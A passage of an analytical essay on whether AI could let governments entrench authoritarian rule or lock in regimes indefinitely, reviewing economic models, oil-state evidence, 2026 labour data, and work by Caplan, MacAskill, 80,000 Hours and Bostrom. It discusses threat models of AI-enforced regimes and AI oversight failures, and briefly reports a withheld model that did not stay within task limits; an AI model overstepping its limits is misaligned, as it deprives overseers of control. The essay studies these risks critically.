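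*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in people because they expect a return through taxes or profits, and because people can affect whether states and companies keep their power. AGI would remove the first reason. They accept that parents may still prefer human teachers, but they think this won't save teachers' jobs, because a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no incentive to fund schools.

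*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), starts from the theory that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. AI could reduce both dangers, because machines would keep the factories running and surveillance would discourage protest. Carvalho adds that personalised virtual worlds might absorb people so completely that they lose interest in politics. He calls his scenario a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to prepare for.

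### When a ruler would concede

Suppose a country's output is 100, and its workers demand a concession that would cost the ruler 8. If he refuses, there is a 20 percent chance of a general strike that stops all their production. When workers produce 60 of the 100, refusing has an expected cost of 12 (20 percent of 60), so he concedes. When machines do most of the work and workers produce only 10, the expected cost falls to 2, so he refuses.

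The ruler changes his mind when labour's output falls below 40, because 20 percent of 40 is 8. That threshold depends on the chance of a strike, so surveillance can have the same effect as automation. The right-hand column below assumes that surveillance halves the chance of a strike.

| Labour produces | Cost of refusing, 20% chance of a strike | Cost of refusing, 10% chance of a strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
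| 60 | 12: he concedes | 6: he refuses |
| 40 | 8: either choice costs the same | 4: he refuses |
| 10 | 2: he refuses | 1: he refuses |

Surveillance could therefore cost workers their leverage long before machines replaced many of them.

The example leaves out votes. An elected government that refuses a popular demand can lose office even if workers produce very little. Retired people do little paid work and can't strike, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* suggests that citizens can also put pressure on technology companies through boycotts. But a boycott works only if people have money to withhold, whereas an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. A democracy could become authoritarian by this pathway only if elections stopped deciding who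 governs. A leader would still have to bring that about, much as in the executive coups that Forethought describes, though automation might make it easier.

Repression also costs money. If a ruler who refuses has to spend 7 on police and prisons, refusing costs him 9 in total when labour produces 10, and he is better off conceding. Automated policing would lower this cost, so how quickly the police automate may matter as much as how quickly factories do.

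A ruler may also fear a revolution more than a strike. If AI raised output to 1,000 and he would lose all of it in a revolution, even a 1 percent chance of revolution would mean an expected loss of 10, which is more than the concession. A richer ruler has more to lose, and buying off the public takes a smaller share of his income. He might therefore pay for generous pensions even if he no longer needed anyone's work. He would be less likely to offer free elections, because he could lose his position that way too.

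Finally, a strike can stop more than the strikers produce. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) compares several mathematical models of how human and AI labour might combine. In one of them, production needs inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so extra AI can't make up for missing people. If labour's 10 came from technicians whose absence would halt half the economy, refusing would have an expected cost of 10, and the ruler would concede.

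Something like this happened in Iran in late 1978, when oil workers, a tiny part of the population, went on strike and cut exports to almost nothing. The Shah left the country in January 1979, but he was also facing huge street protests. A small group of essential workers is usually easier to buy off than a whole nation, so a ruler could pay his technicians very well and concede nothing to everyone else.

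### What oil states suggest about the argument

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its income from a resource, usually oil, instead of from taxes on its citizens. Rentier states are the closest existing examples of governments that don't need their people's money. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, oil provides about 75 percent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30 percent in Norway. Drago and Laine named their "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. The most important question for entrenchment is whether oil keeps autocrats in power.

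Researchers disagree about whether oil and mineral wealth helps entrench authoritarian rule. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Haber and Menaldo (2008) found in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

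The disagreement is partly about method. Many earlier studies compared different countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark, which differ in many ways besides oil. Bad government might also cause oil dependence, because a weak government may fail to build other industries. Haber and Menaldo instead compared each country with itself as its resource income changed. The published version of their study uses data from 1800 to 2006, according to a reply by Andersen and Ross.

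Comparing a country with itself over time better separates the effect of oil from the effects of history and geography. But an average over two centuries can obscure a change in that effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled much of the world's oil and took a large part of the profit, so rulers had less to spend on staying in power. The two sides also measure different outcomes. A dictator who uses oil money to defeat a rival general has made his regime more durable, but he hasn't made the country more authoritarian if the rival would have ruled the same way.

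Oil probably helps some autocrats stay in power, but the effect is uncertain, and specialists dispute it. That is a reason to doubt the strongest versions of the intelligence curse, in which a government's source of income almost determines how it treats people. However, AI could have a larger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials, and its oil will eventually run out. Drago and Laine point out that AI won't run out and will keep improving, so governments that get their income from it would have less reason to develop other industries.

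Countries with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year, and each had a ruler in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

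Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's Sultan Qaboos did when he took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect nearly all serious threats and use drones to defeat an armed uprising. They also point out that a ruler can withdraw welfare once the danger has passed. These worries about future systems are reasonable, but present surveillance is much less effective, as the Iranian protests of January 2026 showed.

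Oman is a better guide to authoritarian convergence than Equatorial Guinea, because convergence doesn't require people to be poor. Omanis became much healthier without gaining the power to remove the sultan. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could produce something similar in rich countries, with lower crime and better public services but less influence for citizens. They warn that redistribution could worsen this loss of influence. If most people lived on state payments, a government that no longer needed their taxes could threaten to stop the payments.

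Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It has put its oil money into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's most stable democracies. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who has advised the finance ministry, attributes much of this to institutions that predated the oil. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and critical newspapers. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that relatively democratic ones did not.

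This is encouraging for established democracies, and it fits the evidence that strong democracies bought Chinese surveillance technology without any decline in their elections. But Norway's government has always depended on its people. About 70 percent of state revenue comes from sources other than oil, much of it from taxes on work and spending. Norwegian voters have therefore kept their economic leverage as well as their votes, so the country's success doesn't show whether votes alone would have been enough.

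Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer to the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and whom the government can deport. Citizens receive generous benefits but can't vote their rulers out. These monarchies show that such an arrangement can last for decades. They were authoritarian before they became rich, however, so they don't show that a democracy would slide into it.

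A government can usually control the oil under its territory, but the profits from AI may go to a company in another country. Carvalho expects many governments to become poorer as a result. They would collect less income tax just as more unemployed people needed support, and foreign AI companies could move their profits to tax havens. Rich families might also avoid tax by producing goods and services for themselves. A family that owned a car factory could convert it to build household robots, which would cook, clean and grow food without any sale or wage for the state to tax.

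A government in this position would have to bargain with AI companies instead of its workers. Carvalho imagines these companies, or the country where they are based, pressuring another country by withdrawing AI services, which would amount to a national strike. An autocrat who replaced his workers with rented AI would therefore transfer their leverage to a foreign supplier. A government could most easily raise revenue without its citizens' cooperation if it controlled its own AI industry or could reliably tax it. The United States and China are currently much closer to this than most other countries.

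### Labour's share of income in 2026

Current data show that this process has hardly begun, if it has begun at all. American workers received 53.0 percent of economic output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to preliminary US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), which covers businesses outside farming, shows that the share fell 1.6 percent, or about 0.9 percentage points, from a year earlier.

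Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at around 60 percent and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. Their figure and the bureau's come from different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show a fall of seven points. On the bureau's own measure, the share has fallen by about 2.6 points from its average for the current decade, which was about 55.6 percent according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*.

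If labour's share of income continued to fall by 0.9 points a year, it would take about 14 years to reach 40 percent, the threshold in the strike example, and almost 50 years to reach 10 percent. But a general strike today would stop a much larger share of American output than the 53 percent of income that goes to labour, because nearly every business still needs people to operate it. Workers may therefore keep more leverage than their share of income suggests.

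Extending the current trend may also give a poor forecast. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first, as machines make the remaining workers more productive, and then collapse before automation is complete. If that model is right, good wages today are little guide to wages later. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, American workers' output per hour rose by 2.1 percent and their hourly pay by 1.0 percent after inflation, so they were a little better off but received a smaller share of output.

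It's also unclear how much of the fall in labour's share is due to AI. Carvalho notes that offshoring and weaker unions had already reduced it over the past fifty years. UA.News cites the economist Raymond Robertson, who blames a shift of income towards owners of capital and thinks automation is displacing some workers.

Employment figures are similarly ambiguous. The unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in September 2026, and employers had 7.5 million job openings. Layoffs hardly changed that month, and 3.4 million people quit their jobs, which people seldom do when they expect to stay unemployed. But hiring has been weaker. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024. In September 2026 they added 29,000, about a third of what economists had forecast.

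Drago and Laine expect slow hiring without many layoffs at the start of automation. They think companies will first stop recruiting junior staff, since this is easier than firing people, and later replace more senior employees. But lower immigration could produce the same pattern, and national totals can't separate the two explanations. Mark Regets of the National Foundation for American Policy links the slower growth of the labour force to the Trump administration's immigration policy, and his organisation estimates that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025.

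Forecasters also expect most people to still have work over the next few years. Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that AI could eventually automate a quarter of all working hours, but that it would displace only 6 to 7 percent of jobs as companies adopt it, and would create some new ones. That would be a shock comparable to a deep recession, but most people would still be paying taxes on their wages.

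All these figures are for the United States, so we can't learn much from them about how much China's government depends on its workers. Drago and Laine propose measuring the share of state revenue that comes from taxing AI companies and their suppliers, which would work in any country that publishes its accounts. In 2022, taxes on all companies provided an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If that share rose towards Norway's 30 percent or Saudi Arabia's 75 percent while taxes on wages shrank, governments would be losing one of their main reasons to care whether their citizens work.

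## The argument that an AI-backed regime could last indefinitely

A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could still collapse when its ruler died, or when his successors stopped believing in the system. The economist Bryan Caplan examined both possibilities in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He asked whether the totalitarian systems of Hitler, Stalin and Mao ended because such systems can't last or because the world was lucky.

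### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan thinks luck played a large part. Nazi Germany fell because foreign armies defeated it, and Hitler could have avoided war with them, since even his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Caplan goes too far when he writes that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, because German officers nearly killed him in July 1944. But they failed, and the regime lasted until the Allies reached Berlin.

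Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors moderated their regimes. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and let writers describe Stalin's crimes, which demoralised loyal Communists. The leaders who removed him suppressed that discussion, but as they aged it became harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and within seven years his reforms had led to the collapse of the Soviet Union. In China, Deng Xiaoping turned towards markets soon after Mao's death. The country remained a dictatorship but was no longer totalitarian.

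Caplan argues that Communist regimes reformed because their leaders had lost faith. Senior officials could see for themselves that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Economic failure doesn't explain the timing of the reforms. Caplan points out that Communist rule was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

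A regime can protect its officials' beliefs by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it then can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. If it instead lets future leaders see the outside world, they lose faith in the regime. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

There are few cases to test this on, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation because the events were so connected. North Korea, where the Kim family has ruled since 1948, is a partial counterexample. The country is very poor, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous.

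The dilemma is also much milder for ordinary authoritarian regimes. Caplan notes that many of them provide reasonable prosperity, so contact with other countries does little to demoralise their officials. China's leaders, for example, already trade with democracies and send students to them without losing power. In the convergence scenario, therefore, the disappearance of freer countries would help a totalitarian ruler more than a merely authoritarian one.

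### How technology or world government could remove these causes

Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would have made much difference. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater threat came from officials who hid their doubts until they reached the top. He therefore worries more about technologies that would help with succession: brain scans that reveal an official's real opinions, drugs or genetic selection that make people docile, and treatments that keep a dictator alive. He thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if they had stayed in perfect health.

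Language models could crudely substitute for the brain scan by searching officials' messages for signs of doubt. But ambitious officials would learn what not to write, as Weibo users did, and a Gorbachev who had kept his opinions to himself for 30 years would probably go undetected.

A totalitarian world government would not face the dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and its economy could stagnate without risking conquest. A world of a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be almost as stable, unless one of them broke up and a new country liberalised. This is an extreme version of the adoption claim. Caplan expects a world government to form democratically, perhaps over centuries, much as the European Union grew out of a trading bloc, but thinks it might later become totalitarian.

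He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He also estimated the chance under particular circumstances.

| Circumstance | Caplan's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Given what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
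| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

The number of countries changes Caplan's estimate far more than technology does. This is partly true by definition, since a world government can hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as before. His 25 percent estimate is more informative, because it means he thought lasting totalitarianism would probably not follow even if a single world state formed. The figures also imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20 percent chance, because 25 percent of anything higher would exceed his overall estimate of 5 percent.

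Caplan admits that these numbers involve guesswork. In a blog post on Econlib (2008), he added that such a regime is probably more likely than most people think. However, his evidence is much more useful for explaining how past regimes ended than for predicting the next thousand years.

### What AGI would add

People still run the regime in all of Caplan's scenarios. "AGI and Lock-in", a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that Forethought dates to October 2022, considers what would happen if AI ran it instead. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises and extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

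Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in once the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. This definition covers more than permanent rule. For example, if it became certain that China and not the United States would dominate the world, that could affect everything afterwards, even though China's government might still change a great deal. Lasting authoritarian rule concerns a narrower case, in which a government fixes a set of goals and AI carries them out indefinitely.

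People die, and their successors want different things. But if a regime stores its goals in an AI model, a computer can copy them exactly, because the model consists of numbers. Suppose that each stored copy of a binary digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a given year, and that once a year a computer compares three copies and restores the majority value. It makes a mistake only if at least two copies flip in the same year, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three would have to flip, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100 million. A large model contains trillions of digits and would need more copies, but every extra pair makes an error almost 300 times less likely. This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't apply to a saboteur who can reach all of them.

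A written constitution can survive for centuries while judges change what it means. An AI system that understood what the founders wanted could apply their wishes to cases they never imagined. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. All police and military AI would obey the constitution, refer disputes to the central system, and stop anybody from building forces that didn't obey it. Because AI systems may change as they learn, the government would regularly reload the original version and have it check the newer ones.

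This would address two of Caplan's causes. The system would have no successor to choose, and its officials' beliefs would hardly matter because the officials would no longer run anything important. Gorbachev could reform the Soviet Union because the Party, the army and the police took orders from its leader. A reformer under an AI-enforced constitution might win over every human official and still be unable to change the law.

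**Keeping out disruption.** MacAskill begins with a country, company or alliance that already dominates the world. But a country without that dominance could also lock in its own government if it kept a stable share of world power. Rival countries could even agree on a permanent treaty enforced by AI, if each could verify that the others' weapons obeyed it.

Each step depends on several assumptions.

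| Step | Alignment | Hardware | Rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storing the goals | The model really has the goals its makers intended | Copies fail independently, and someone or something replaces old machines | Nobody can alter most of the copies |
| Interpreting and enforcing them | The AI applies the goals to new situations as the founders would have, and newer versions don't drift | Robots, chips and power plants can keep order without willing human staff | No group inside the country can secretly build its own AI forces |
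| Keeping out disruption | Military AI remains obedient during a war or an emergency | Enough factories and computers survive any disaster to rebuild the rest | The regime stays stronger than everyone else, or defence stays easier than attack |

The claim about storage is the best supported part of the argument, since computers already copy data with very few errors. The alignment assumptions, that AI reliably has and keeps the goals its makers intend, are much weaker. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld in September 2026, didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, and perfect copies of such a model would have the same fault.

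MacAskill also describes a regime that wouldn't need to be totalitarian. If a government could design most of the beings it ruled, whether AI systems or people, it could make them loyal and would have no reason to watch them. Nobody would feel oppressed or want independent parties or ways of life, so none would exist. The population would resemble the docile one Caplan feared. This scenario is the most speculative part of the argument.

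### How 80,000 Hours rates the risk

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that might do the most good, uses "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that lasts for many thousands of years or forever. Such a regime would have to emerge, dominate the world or a large part of it, and then entrench itself. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates the chance of this over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses:

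- a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible
- a 25 percent chance that a leader or group then tries to use it
- a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds

The result is about 0.3 percent, though 80,000 Hours is very unsure of all three numbers. The second, the chance that a leader tries, looks low to me, because about half the world's countries are autocracies, and it would be surprising if none of their leaders tried to stay in power forever once it became possible. If an attempt were certain, the result would be about 1.25 percent. The last number is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist, so the danger would grow if people took the low estimate as a reason not to resist.

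80,000 Hours ranks the problem below its top priorities mainly because of this low probability, even though it thinks the outcome could be as bad as human extinction or worse. It also doubts that most people can do much about the problem. War, resistance and failed successions have ended past totalitarian regimes, and few of its readers can influence these. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours calls the problem an "emerging challenge", meaning one that could be extremely pressing but whose nature is unclear and whose solutions are undeveloped.

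Caplan's 5 percent estimate covers a thousand years. Over the same period, a risk of 0.3 percent per century adds up to about 3 percent, so the two estimates are fairly close. They measure slightly different things, however. Caplan counted only world governments, while 80,000 Hours thinks the most likely danger may be a dictator who keeps permanent control of one great power.

MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, seems more worried about lock-in generally. He expects this century to settle about a third of the current uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be, and attributes most of that to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. Good institutions could also become permanent, so the one-third figure isn't an estimate of the chance of permanent dictatorship.

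Very few people have worked on any of these numbers. 80,000 Hours knew of nobody who focused entirely on stable totalitarianism. A commenter in the online discussion *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* could list little beyond Caplan's essay and some writing on related subjects. A newer group, Formation Research, studies lock-in, which *Here Are The Pathways* defines as a feature of the world staying stable for centuries or longer.

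### How low the risk of collapse would have to be

Entrenchment and lock-in differ so much in scale that evidence for one barely supports the other. If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its half-life is the time by which it has a 50 percent chance of having collapsed.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
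| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 23 years | 5% | about 6 in 100 trillion |
| 1.5% | 46 years | 22% | about 1 in 3.7 million |
| 0.3% | 231 years | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

Halving the yearly risk from 3 percent to 1.5 percent would matter a great deal to the people living under the regime, since many of them would never see it end, but it would still have almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Even a regime with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 10 million.

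The evidence about present systems suggests much smaller changes. Even on the generous estimate, facial recognition lowers the yearly risk from 5 percent to about 4.7 percent, which extends the half-life only from 13.5 years to 14.4.

Long-lived autocracies aren't good evidence of lock-in either. A regime with a 3 percent risk of falling each year has about a 9 percent chance of lasting 78 years, as the Kim family's has in North Korea. If 30 such regimes had started in 1948, we would expect two or three to still be in power by chance alone.

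Real risks aren't constant. New regimes may be fragile, and old ones may become weak or complacent. But the calculation shows that the argument for lock-in depends on whether a very different kind of regime is possible, one with a far lower risk of falling. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that a new AI-backed regime faces a 3 percent risk of falling each year, and a 5 percent chance that it has found a way to reduce this to 0.1 percent. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 1.8 percent, and practically all of that comes from the second possibility. Studies of cameras and censorship can't establish whether such a regime is possible.

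### What could still end such a regime

Somebody has to tell the AI what to enforce. If its instructions are permanent, everyone in the ruling group has an unusually strong reason to fight over them beforehand, because the losers will never get another chance. If the instructions can change, rivals can try to seize the authority to change them, and the death of whoever holds that authority would bring back the succession problem. A ruler could avoid this only by binding himself as well as his successors, which dictators seldom want to do.

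MacAskill's example of an immortal Stalin has a similar difficulty. He imagines Stalin copying his mind or training an AI to imitate him, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The copies would share Stalin's values, including his desire to be in charge, and would know how he treated colleagues who might replace him. Engineers would have to change the copies to accept a lower rank, which again requires very precise control over what an AI system wants.

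I think this objection is strong when a ruler wants to keep personal control, but weaker once an AI system enforces fixed goals. Human factions might still hate each other, but they would have no army to fight over.

Unforeseen events could also end the regime. Caplan cites Stalin, among other examples, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* replies that after AGI, people would be much less likely to lose their influence through a mistake. MacAskill also expects a society to eventually discover nearly everything it can, after which new inventions will no longer cause upheavals.

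Both replies concern a distant and very advanced society. A regime would first have to survive the period when AI was changing technology fastest, while following goals its founders wrote before most of those changes. Later, even rare disasters would limit how long it could last. If AI prevented every coup, uprising and succession crisis, but wars and natural disasters together had a 0.1 percent chance of ending the regime each year, it would have at least an even chance of ending within 693 years. Stored copies of the AI would help the regime restart after a disaster if enough machines survived to run them and nobody else had taken over.

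An AI system can fail even when its data is intact. A commenter in *The Control Problem*, another forum discussion, objects that people treat error correction as though it could guarantee the behaviour of a whole AI system. A forum comment isn't strong evidence, but the point seems right. Error correction can show that a file hasn't changed, but not that the original goals were right or that the AI will apply them sensibly to technology invented after its training.

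Reloading the original to check newer versions may also fail if the newer systems are so much more capable that the original can't understand what they are doing. The regime could keep the newer systems simple enough for the original to supervise, but it would then give up some of its technological lead, which would be safe only if it had no serious competitors.

Most of the other objections therefore depend on the objection about competition between states. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest of the world. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its discoverer could exploit it. The published methods and falling costs of AI support his view. But if AI automates its own research, a possibility discussed in Forethought's work on coups, a lead of a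 few months could become very large, and a country that learned its rival's methods would still need the computers to catch up.

A regime wouldn't have to conquer everyone to last indefinitely if defence became permanently easier than attack. Forethought suggests that this could happen after people settle other star systems, since whoever first held a system might be able to keep it indefinitely. On Earth, nuclear weapons already help some regimes deter invasion, but they don't stop foreign governments from imposing sanctions, helping defectors or sabotaging computers. A rival with better AI might also eventually find a way around the nuclear deterrent. A country that locked in its government while others kept changing would have to keep withstanding these threats.

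## How the scenario compares with other accounts of AI and state power

In authoritarian convergence, states gain too much control over their citizens. Some writers are equally worried that AI will leave governments too weak to protect anyone, and Nick Bostrom has suggested that only much stronger controls could rule out certain catastrophes. A measure that reduces one of these dangers can increase another, so the right response to convergence depends partly on how likely the other dangers are.

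### Too strong a state or too weak a state

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to keep order and a society strong enough to restrain it. They call a state that overpowers society a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state, and a state too weak to govern an "absent Leviathan". Free countries occupy the narrow corridor between the two. They stay there only if state and society both keep gaining strength, because if one stops, the other pulls ahead.

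*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score the power of state and society over each country's history. Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. Colombia reaches only moderate scores by 2019 (6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state), and the Democratic Republic of Congo ends at about 3.2 on both. These results match the book's classification, but this only weakly supports the theory because the models had probably learned about the book in training. The paper's history is also unreliable in places. It has Congolese state power rising under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu seized power in 1965.

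Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. AGI would change what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility, a government's ability to measure its society. Governments keep registers of births, property and income because they can regulate only what they can measure. AGI could analyse far more information about people in real time, which would help a government both provide services and control people.

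Cheap monitoring could also lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every minor offence. Bullock and colleagues' example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions because it had learned from human drivers. Police usually overlook this in a person, but regulators could see that the software did it routinely. Suppose someone commits a petty offence every week and now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fine each time. They would expect about one fine every 19 years, but under perfect enforcement they would get 52 a year.

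One possible benefit, according to Bullock and colleagues, is that legislators would have to repeal bad laws that people tolerate only because the police rarely enforce them. But this requires legislators who answer to the public. An autocrat might keep the bad laws, detect every offence and prosecute only his critics. Each prosecution would be legally correct, but the critic would have no effective way to contest being singled out.

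AGI could also weaken the state by helping people hide their activities from it. People could use it to create false identities or financial structures too complicated for investigators to follow, and billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than officials could monitor. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". They point out that electronic payments have helped suppress black markets in countries like India, while Bitcoin has given money launderers new options.

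They don't predict which side will win, and the state may win against some groups and lose to others. A government could track every nurse and bus driver while a bank or criminal gang with better AI concealed its money. The state would then be too strong for ordinary citizens to resist but too weak to control powerful organisations. The corridor can't easily represent this, because it gives society a single level of strength.

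*Algorithmic A-Legality* suggests that authoritarian states could also end up too weak. It predicts that they will lose control over autonomous programs and that competition in AI will draw them into the booms and busts of the global economy. A crash would be especially dangerous if automation had already left many people without work. However, China's government survived the financial crisis of 2008, so a downturn alone is unlikely to bring down a strong autocracy.

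In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock compares liberal democracy to a tightrope walker who is hit by a gust of wind with each big advance in technology. The comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because countries can return after a fall. South Korea moved from military dictatorship to democracy in the late 1980s. It matters for convergence whether AI would make such a return harder. It might, especially after a fall into despotism, because a strong state can use AI against the people who want to restrain it.

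Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, describes a similar choice in a 2025 TED talk. He expects chaos if developers release powerful AI to everyone, because fake media would flood the public and hacking and biological attacks would become easier. But if governments and companies keep it to themselves, he expects a dystopia in which they hold unprecedented wealth and power. He wants a "narrow path" between the two, in which anyone who gains power from AI is also responsible for how they use it.

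Harris focuses mainly on who has access to AI, while Acemoglu and Robinson focus on the balance of power between a state and its people. Wider access doesn't always make citizens stronger. China's open-weight models, for example, are available to everyone but also make censorship cheaper. A country could therefore have both the chaos and the dystopia Harris describes at the same time. Chaos could also lead to dystopia if frightened voters accepted controls they would otherwise have rejected.

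### When mass surveillance might prevent a catastrophe

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most developed argument that such controls might be necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would probably have failed, because scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery, and nobody could have removed all the world's glass and metal.

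His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- There is no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests conflict.
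- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

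If destruction became that easy, the police would have to stop every attack before it happened. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

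The calculation about false positives in Xinjiang applies here too. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to use such a weapon whatever the punishment. If the figure were one in a million, there would be about 8,000 such people in a world of 8 billion. A test that was 99 percent accurate in both directions would flag nearly all of them, along with 80 million harmless people.

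Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a test that wrongly flags no more than one harmless person in 10,000. Such accuracy is more plausible than it sounds, because the tag would observe what people were doing with their hands, whereas the platform in Xinjiang relied on clues such as petrol purchases. But a scientist working on a vaccine might look much like one working on a weapon.

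If states followed Bostrom's argument, what the adoption claim describes would become policy. He writes that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the surveillance needed to prevent it. He likens a country that refused, out of respect for its citizens' constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Democracies would then adopt an autocrat's methods because other countries insisted, and people would have no freer country to compare their own with.

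Bostrom himself raises the main objection, which is that the controls could produce a permanent tyranny. He warns that even a system kept in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. Ubiquitous surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of the system and showing officials only the information they need. But these bodies could restrain a government only while they remained independent. Hungary's government, for example, weakened its courts before it expanded facial recognition.

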